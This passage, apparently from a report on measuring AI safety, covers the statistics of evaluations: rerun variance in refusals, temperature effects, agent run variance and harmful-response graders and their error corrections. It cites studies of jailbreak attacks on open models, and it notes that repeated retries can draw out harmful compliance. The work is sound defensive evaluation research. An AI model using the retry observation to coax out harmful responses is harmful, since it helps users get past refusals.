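The split also depends on what the evaluator measures, so a company can't assume that the split from someone else's test applies to its own. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and colleagues gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times each. If we set aside the differences between models, their figures imply that reruns produced about 18% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 69% of the variance in the number of ideas listed.

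Miller describes a way to remove within-prompt variance entirely when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice question without written reasoning. The evaluator uses the probability the model assigned to that token instead of sampling an answer. This rarely works for harmful responses, because the label usually depends on the whole text.

### Why lowering the temperature is no remedy

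Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get rid of randomness between responses to the same prompt, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature.

Suppose again that x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each response is a single token. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every prompt with x above 0.5 scores 1 and every other prompt scores 0. Compared with temperature 1, the variance within prompts drops from 1/6 to zero and the variance between prompts rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for one generation stays at 1/4. Drawing more generations per prompt reduces that total towards 1/12 at temperature 1 but has no effect at temperature 0.

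Lowering the temperature to 0 can also shift the score. Suppose that in normal use, at temperature 1, a model would respond harmfully to each of the company's prompts 20% of the time, and its first token determines whether it refuses. At temperature 0 it would always refuse, and the company would report a harmful response rate of 0%.

Real responses are longer than one token, and changing the temperature doesn't shift their harmfulness in a predictable direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that the versions of a small Llama model they had trained gave more harmful responses on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but they found no clear difference for versions of a Mistral model. They recommend testing at all the settings available to users. An evaluator who tests at only one should use the deployment setting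 and state it as a condition of the claim.

### Larsen's study of refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of this variation in a safety test. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and were plain requests without any added text designed to defeat the model's safety training. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

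For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once.

| Model | Label changed across all 20 settings | Across five seeds at temperature 0 | Across five seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These figures count a prompt as changed if even one label in 20 is different, so they grow with the number of tries and are much higher than the chance that a single rerun changes a label. Using three labels instead of two also raises them. With two labels, the average across models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as harmful, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe.

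Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the grader. Larsen looked for prompts whose five responses at that temperature were identical character for character, so any difference in labels had to come from the grader. The grader gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Grader noise therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed labels, or 11%, and possibly more, because the check covers only prompts with identical responses. If the grader was equally inconsistent on the remaining Qwen 2.5 prompts, it would have produced about 51 changes by itself, more than half of the total. Larsen couldn't run the check on the other two models. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

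The instability was also concentrated in one subject. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to models' uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. The roughly 100 unstable copyright prompts make up more than a tenth of the test, so the test would probably have looked much more stable without them.

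It's unclear how far these findings apply to current frontier models, which are larger than the four small models tested and have had different safety training. But rerunning a test at several seeds and checking the grader on identical responses would work for any model.

### A verdict on one prompt and an average over many

Larsen also estimated how often a single response to a prompt agrees with the majority label. For Llama, one response matched the majority across all 20 settings 92.5% of the time. When the temperature was fixed and the majority was taken over five seeds, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three responses instead of one raised the rate at temperature 1 to 94.8%.

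Someone who needs to know whether a model responds safely to a particular prompt, for example to check whether a known weakness has been fixed, should therefore run the prompt several times. The majority label can still mislead, because a prompt that draws a harmful response in 3 of 20 tries would be labeled safe even though a user who keeps trying will eventually get a harmful response. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one full compliance, Larsen estimated that the median expected number of tries before the first compliance was two.

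Overall benchmark scores probably vary little between runs, because most changes in individual responses cancel out when averaged over hundreds of prompts. Larsen warns that these scores may be highly sensitive to the seed, but didn't measure this. Suppose a quarter of the 876 prompts each have an independent 50% chance of producing a harmful response in any run, which is worse than anything Larsen found, and the rest never change. The number of harmful responses then varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(219 × 0.25) = 7.4, or 0.8 percentage points of the overall rate.

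*AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows the same contrast in real data. It ran one model five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. Half of the combinations passed in some runs and failed in others, but the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### When the model has to be right every time

For some claims, the average failure rate is the wrong quantity to measure. Two models could both respond harmfully 1% of the time, but the first always fails on the same 1% of prompts and never on the others, while the second has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. After 20 tries at every prompt, the first model will still have failed on only 1% of prompts, but the second will have failed at least once on about 18%.

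The remedies also differ. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 frontier models as agents, notes that developers can target failures on a fixed set of tasks but not failures that change between runs. It asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and asks evaluators to report how much results vary for each task.

A consistency score measures this directly, as the probability that all of k attempts succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied it to tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues drew six responses per prompt and calculated the probability that four of the six, picked at random,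 would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, that probability is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One wrong response in six is enough to reduce it to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four prompts in a family gives the probability of 16 correct responses out of 16.

| Model | One try | Four tries at the same prompt | All 16 tries in a family |
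|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 responses had to be correct. Repeating the same prompt accounts for at most about 2 points of that drop. Most of the drop appears only when the model also has to answer all four versions of the question correctly. Across all 18 models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes.

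Part of the drop occurs because small error rates compound over repeated tries. A model that made independent mistakes on 1% of its tries would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so 86% isn't an estimate of reliability on everyday requests.

The test doesn't cover refusals, but an evaluator can calculate the same score for them, as the probability that none of k responses to a harmful request is harmful. This score has its own standard error and can't replace the error bar on the average rate.

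### Repeated runs of agents

An agent takes many steps, so an early difference between runs has more opportunity to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models through two scaffolds on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the model's recommended temperature, for a total of 60,000 task runs.

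Scores on the whole set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs, with standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread, and it lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug before the runs diverged. One continued with "Let me search" and looked inside a single file, while the other continued with "Let me check" and searched the whole directory. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens.

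The spread between runs also gives an estimate of within-task variance. DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym scaffold, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks, which corresponds to a within-task variance of 0.015² × 500 = 0.11. That is half of the total variance at its average score of 34.4%. The agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five tries and 15.5% all five times.

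Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a difference between two agents. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. These numbers apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks.

Longer and more specialised tasks can be much noisier. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) had agents find and operate scientific software under 432 configurations, which differed in the model, the time limit, the information provided and other settings. It ran each configuration five times on each of four tasks. In 42% of cases the agent finished in some runs and not in others. Even among runs where the agent made a genuine attempt, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of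 the variance in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for the rest. Averaging five runs raises the share of variance due to real differences from 46% to 81%, by the same arithmetic as for generations. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 on the same task in another.

All of these are capability tests. An agent that attempts something harmful goes through the same kind of process, so a single run that ends without harm is weak evidence about that scenario. An average over many scenarios will be steadier, as is an average over many prompts.

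### When the claim is about a training method

Everything so far concerns one finished model, but training is also partly random. The training seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples, and a different seed would have produced a slightly different model.

A claim about a released model doesn't need to cover variation between training runs, because users get only that model and its training seed is fixed. But if the company claims that its new training method makes models safer, the claim also covers models that the method would produce with other seeds. Comparing one model from the new method with one from the old can't separate the effect of the method from chance differences between the two training runs.

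Fraser and colleagues measured this variation for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave every saved version the 440 unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench and measured the share that it fulfilled.

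Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination and with every seed, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

That 9-point gap isn't all due to training, because Fraser and colleagues sampled these responses at temperature 0.7. With 440 prompts and a rate near 78%, reruns of a single model would have a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of five reruns would typically be no more than about 4.6 points. The training seed therefore probably contributed, but this was the widest of 20 gaps, so a typical gap is smaller. Results at temperature 0 also varied between seeds. Fraser and colleagues attribute all of that variation to training, though Larsen's results suggest some of it could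 come from the server's arithmetic.

Suppose the rates of models trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points (an assumed figure), and that the test itself adds no error. The standard error of the difference between two methods, with S training runs each, is

√(2 × 3² / S)

With one training run per method, the standard error of the difference between the two methods is 4.2 points, but the company can't estimate it from its own data because a single run per method can't be used to measure variation between seeds. With five runs per method, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, and the 95% interval extends 4.4 points either side of the estimate after allowing for having only ten models. More test prompts would not narrow this interval. An effect as large as the one Fraser and colleagues found would be obvious with so few runs, but a 3-point improvement from a new safety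 method would not.

Fine-tuning a small model five times is affordable. Fraser and colleagues paid $17 to $38 each time they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch five times to get an error bar. They can instead limit the claim to the model they trained, or repeat the comparison on smaller models and argue separately that the result applies to the frontier model.

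That argument needs evidence, because a claim about fine-tuning in general has to hold across base models and datasets as well as seeds. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets, its harmfulness went down instead of up, possibly because OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. Training the Llama model with five seeds would not have revealed this difference.

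## Errors and disagreement among graders

All the calculations so far assume that the grader's labels are correct. If the company's grader mislabels some responses, or if people disagree about which responses are harmful, the 20% figure has an additional source of error.

### Four problems with labels

A grader may label the same response differently on different runs, as Larsen's grader sometimes did. An evaluator can measure this by running the grader several times on the same responses, but only if each run generates a new answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran nine model graders three times on each response. At first, 99.8% of the repeat runs were identical to the last character, which made the graders look perfectly consistent, but the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored answers. Anand discovered the problem from the identifier attached to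 each answer.

A grader may also be consistently strict or lenient. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers to include some points and omit others, so he or she knew the correct label for each point. The grader credited 10.4% of the missing points but overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

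Some graders treat one model differently from another, perhaps because of the length or style of its responses. Leniency toward only one model can put the models in the wrong order, whereas a grader that makes the same errors with every model will still tend to rank them correctly, as long as it does better than guessing.

Finally, people disagree about what is harmful. No improvement to a model grader can settle which of them it should agree with.

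*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a grader's consistency before comparing it with people. The check is to make small changes to the grader's instructions, such as typos and synonyms, and see whether its scores stay stable. Only graders that pass are then compared with people, which can show whether they are consistently stricter or more lenient than people. Scores may not stay stable when instructions change. When Weng, Li and Martin (2026) reworded safety classifiers' instructions in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, the "unsafe" probability for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30.

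### Why agreement does not establish correctness

The simplest way to compare two graders is to count how often their labels match. But two graders who both call most responses safe will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the company's grader and a human expert each label 100 of the 500 responses harmful, and their labels match on 450, so observed agreement is 90%. Two graders who each labeled a random 20% of responses harmful would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of responses, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

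Kappa is especially useful when harm is rare, because it corrects for chance agreement. If two graders each call 1% of responses harmful, they would agree on about 98% of responses even if they assigned those labels at random. If they agreed on 99%, kappa would be only about 0.5, and each grader would have flagged only half of the responses that the other called harmful.

A high kappa between a grader and expert labels is evidence that the grader is right, to the extent that the experts are right. Two model graders may make the same mistakes, so a high kappa between them shows only that they apply similar standards.

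Statistics that use one grader and no human labels are even less informative about correctness. Zhu calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the grader's labels and 0.523 for the correct labels, even though the grader had mislabeled 4.7% of points. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

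Adding graders can also improve consistency more than accuracy. Anand compared model graders with experts on news summaries written by different systems. Using nine graders and 50 articles instead of one grader and 10 articles raised the reliability of the system scores from 0.71 to 0.96. The correlation between the graders' ranking of the systems and the experts' rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the graders were little better than chance at picking the experts' top three systems.

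### Disagreement among people

Evaluators usually settle disagreement among human graders by majority vote. This treats disagreement as noise, on the assumption that there is a right answer, that some graders miss it, and that more graders or better instructions will bring the result closer to it. The opposing view is that graders with different values can reach different answers without anyone making a mistake, so a majority vote discards information.

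Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found support for both views in an existing dataset in which 123 people each judged 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted when that person would label a conversation unsafe, then compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

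Some of the differences were mistakes. The instructions were to judge whether the chatbot's response was safe, but some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Other differences came from gaps in the policy, which didn't specify whether it was enough for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some people objected to such responses, while the experts called them safe.

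A third group of differences was demographic. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to label this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age causes the difference. They also acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

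In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that disagreement among graders reflects real differences between them. They asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and recorded each person's background and moral outlook. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. Li and colleagues argue that traits could never explain much of the variance, because most of it lies between prompts.

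Their better evidence is that individuals' ratings are predictable. When GPT-4.1 saw 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. If people differed only through random error, seeing their own ratings wouldn't improve the predictions. But the improvement might come partly from learning that someone rates everything high, which reflects strictness rather than a different view of what is harmful. Each person also rated each prompt only once, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from people rating inconsistently. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so disagreement on an ordinary safety test would probably be smaller.

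Differences between groups also appear with images. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher average harm ratings than men did.

I think the evidence shows that not all disagreement is noise, but it doesn't establish how much reflects values. An evaluator can choose an error bar without knowing this, because the choice depends on the claim. If the company claims that responses break its written policy, raters who misread the policy are a source of error, and training them is the right remedy. If it claims that people would find the responses harmful, the raters represent a wider population, and their differences belong in the error estimate. For instance, if individual raters' harmful-response rates have a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure), using five raters leaves a standard error of 8/√5 = 3.6 points, regardless of how many responses they label.

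For the second kind of claim, majority vote can also hide differences between models. If 40% of people find each of model A's responses harmful and 10% find each of model B's harmful, a large enough panel would vote every response safe. Both models would then get a harmful-response rate of 0%. Reporting the average share of people who object would preserve the difference.

Language models used as graders also disagree with one another. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

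### How grader errors distort a low rate

Once the company has decided whose judgement counts, it can measure its model grader against those people's labels. It can then describe the grader's errors by sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that the grader labels harmful, and specificity, the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless.

Take a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97, and 10,000 responses of which 1%, or 100, are harmful. The grader flags 90 of those. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 9,900 harmless responses, which is 297. The observed rate is therefore 387 in 10,000, or 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flags are false. In general,

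observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 39% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 12% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 3% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. For this grader, the threshold is 23%. A company that checked the grader on a model with a true rate of 20% would find the observed rate almost exactly right. It might then trust the grader on a much safer model, where the observed rate would be nearly four times too high.

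Grader errors also distort comparisons between models. If one model's true rate of harmful responses is 1% and another's is 2%, the observed rates are 3.9% and 4.7%. The second model's observed rate is only 22% higher, although it gives harmful responses twice as often.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

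The corrected rate is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087/0.87 = 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and any error in them carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

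[ observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where n is the number of responses that the model grader labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses with human labels as well. If the company has 200 of each, the standard error is 1.4 points, on an estimate of 1%. Almost all of it comes from the uncertainty about specificity. Grading a million more responses would leave it at 1.4 points, while knowing the grader's error rates exactly would cut it to 0.2.

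An evaluator can also include this uncertainty in the corrected estimate by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studies reviews of scientific papers, applied the correction to a model grader with sensitivity 0.871 and specificity 0.968. It drew a new sample of papers and new values for the two error rates in each of 10,000 repetitions. The specificity came from 94 cases, so its standard error is 1.8 points, which is too large to measure a harmful-response rate of 1% reliably.

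### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A company that can afford human labels could skip the model grader and estimate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when human labels alone are better, assuming that model labels are free and unlimited. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the corrected model-grader estimate has the smaller variance only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For the grader in the example above, the true rate has to be above about 4.4% for the corrected estimate to have the smaller variance. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tried on votes from Chatbot Arena did well enough to beat human labels alone, although one did on an easier test.

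Newer methods use the human labels more efficiently. One of them, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the model grader only to adjust for an unlucky sample:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the human-labeled responses)

Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen responses and find 1.2% harmful. The grader flags 4.5% of those responses but only 3.9% of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many harmful responses. The method therefore subtracts λ times this 0.6-point difference from the human rate, choosing λ to minimize the estimate's variance. Here the best λ is roughly 0.23, which lowers the estimate to 1.06%. If the grader is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate is just the human rate.

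The formulas give the following standard errors for the example grader, with 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited model labels:

| Method | True rate of 1% | True rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 points | 1.26 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 0.63 points | 0.74 points |
| PPI++ | 0.28 points | 0.64 points |

PPI++ halves the standard error when the true rate is 20%, as much as about 2,900 extra human labels would, but reduces it by only a tenth when the true rate is 1%. Model graders are therefore least useful for measuring the low rates that many developers hope to report, unless their specificity is far higher than 0.97.

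Two 2026 papers offer alternatives. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives an estimator that, for yes-or-no labels, performs the same as PPI++ in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates failure rates from both kinds of label while placing limits on how bad the grader can be.

Which method to use depends largely on where the human labels come from. PPI++ requires labels on a random sample of the responses under study. If the company reuses an old labeled set with a higher share of harmful responses, the estimate will be biased. The correction for sensitivity and specificity allows this reuse, as Lee and colleagues stress, provided the grader's error rates haven't changed.

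*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be when an evaluator assumes that a grader has the same error rates on two models. Suppose both models have a true harmful-response rate of 1%, but the grader's specificity is 0.97 for model A and 0.95 for model B. If the evaluator measures the grader's error rates on A and uses them for both models, it will report corrected harmful-response rates of 1% for A and 3.3% for B.

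Fiedler found a real case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Youden's J, a measure of grader quality equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
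|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.8 points | |
| Raw labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave a worse result than no correction, and its interval excluded the true value. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead.

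Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models. But passing this check doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

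### Graders on responses to adversarial prompts

These were tests of knowledge, where the right answer is rarely disputed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examines graders in a harder setting, where they judge responses that researchers obtained by trying to defeat a model's safety training.

The study sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models, either directly or using one of four attack methods. People labeled 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful, which made 1,437 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The researchers compared these labels with those of four widely used safety graders, including Meta's LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

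The main comparison used a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the graders did only slightly better than that. Accuracy also depended on the model under test. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Changing the threshold at which a grader calls a response harmful didn't help, as the scores from a grader called JailJudge show. On responses from the Llama model, it scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

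The correction for sensitivity and specificity is also unusable when accuracy is this low. On a sample split evenly between positives and negatives, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. At 50% accuracy, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is therefore zero, and the correction divides by zero. At 57% accuracy, J is 0.14, and the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by about seven.

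Using a panel of graders didn't solve the problem, because the graders tended to make the same mistakes. On several of the requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One grader was 54% accurate overall but only 17% accurate on responses that the other three had all mislabeled. If the graders had made their mistakes independently, its accuracy on those responses would have stayed near 54%.

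Grader errors can change which attack looks most effective. In one paper's comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. False flags also accumulate when a test counts a prompt as a failure if the grader flags any of several responses. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of 20 harmless responses 46% of the time. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

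The study's main limit is that people labeled only responses that another model grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved effort, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal, but it removed nearly all the easy cases. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't describe ordinary traffic. If a grader labeled 9,000 plain refusals correctly and was right on half of another 1,000 responses, its overall accuracy would be 95%. The study also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. Measuring that would require people to label a random sample of the unflagged responses too.

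The human labels counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work, so a grader built to look for usable instructions would disagree with the labels on those responses. The four graders are older, specialised classifiers, so the study doesn't establish how well current frontier models would grade the same responses. It does show that a grader can agree closely with people on ordinary responses and still be inaccurate on adversarial ones.

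### The reliability ceiling with a single grader

A grader that is right on average can still mislead if it favours some models over others. Anand calculated how far this limits a comparison, using a reliability coefficient, which is the share of score variance that reflects real differences. Hardy and colleagues' study of agent leaderboards uses a similar coefficient.

Four parts of the variance matter for a ranking:

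- V(system) is the variance between the systems' true average scores.
- V(system × prompt) arises because some prompts suit some systems.
- V(system × grader) arises because some graders favour some systems.
- V(rest) covers three-way combinations and differences between runs.

A grader who is equally lenient with everyone adds the same amount to every score, so general leniency doesn't appear. With P prompts, G graders and one run each,

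reliability = V(system) / [ V(system) + V(system × prompt)/P + V(system × grader)/G + V(rest)/(P × G) ]

Now set G to 1 and let P grow without limit. The terms divided by P vanish, but V(system × grader) stays as it was:

highest possible reliability with one grader = V(system) / [ V(system) + V(system × grader) ]

Adding prompts gives a more precise estimate of how one grader scores the systems, but it doesn't show how another grader would score them.

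Anand measured the ceiling by having nine model graders score 42 systems (14 models, each with three sets of instructions) from 0 to 5 on prompts from three public benchmarks. The graders also scored a similar set of systems on prompts chosen to reveal differences between them. The nine included a deliberately weak grader, an outdated one and a duplicate of another grader, so Anand treats the scores from the six current models as the main result.

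| Source of prompts | Ceiling, all nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 |

On MT-Bench, a single grader from either group can't reach 0.8, a conventional minimum, however many prompts an evaluator adds. Averaging two graders halves the interaction term and raises the ceiling to 0.75 for the group of nine or 0.89 for the group of six. These estimates are uncertain. The single-grader ceiling for the six is 0.798, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87, so the small gap between it and 0.8 shouldn't be given much weight. Any group of graders that differ in which systems they favour has a ceiling, but its height depends on which graders the evaluator includes.

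Anand found that resampling only the prompts gave intervals between 1.3 and 2.8 times too narrow for comparing two systems under one grader.

The ceiling was much higher when the graders chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. In a smaller experiment, four graders compared each system with the same baseline model, and the single-grader ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. Graders who disagree about whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree on which of two responses is better.

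Pairwise comparison introduced position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and for one system the gap was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points, smaller than either gap. Evaluators can run every comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of grader calls.

These benchmarks all measure the quality of answers, not their safety, so the numbers don't apply to harmful-response rates. The algebra still applies, and the *Coin Flip* results suggest that safety graders also treat models differently. An interaction between graders and models doesn't average out over many responses, unlike the interaction Messing found between graders and individual responses. A company that wants to say model A is safer than model B under any competent grader therefore needs several graders.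 The pairwise method can replace them only for determining which model is safer, because it can't supply a harmful-response rate.

The graders should also come from different developers. In Anand's tests of five open-weight graders, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them, and running the same model through a second provider added almost no independent information. Using human graders doesn't easily solve the problem either. On the news summaries, experts' bias toward particular systems was several times larger than model graders' bias, relative to the real differences between systems, and crowd workers' bias was larger still.

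## Variation from who writes the rubric and how it is worded

Five graders from five developers would all use the same rubric, so their agreement would not show whether another safety team would have written the same rules.

### Wording, threshold and definition

Two rubrics for the same test can differ in three ways. They may differ only in wording, as when one author writes that a response "must not" give instructions and another that it "is prohibited from" giving them. They may set different thresholds, so that partial compliance counts as harmful under one rubric but only full compliance does under the other. Or they may define harm differently, for example as whether a response would help somebody do damage or whether readers would find it offensive.

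Averaging over wordings makes sense because nobody wants to make a claim about just one phrasing. If the company graded its responses under ten paraphrases of its rubric, the average would be a better estimate of the rate it wants to measure, and the spread of the ten rates would show how far off a single paraphrase could be.

Averaging scores over different definitions of harm combines measurements of different things. Suppose 10% of model A's responses would help somebody do damage and 30% are offensive, while for model B the figures are 30% and 10%. Both models average 20%, although B gives dangerous help three times as often. Adding more definitions would not make the average more meaningful.

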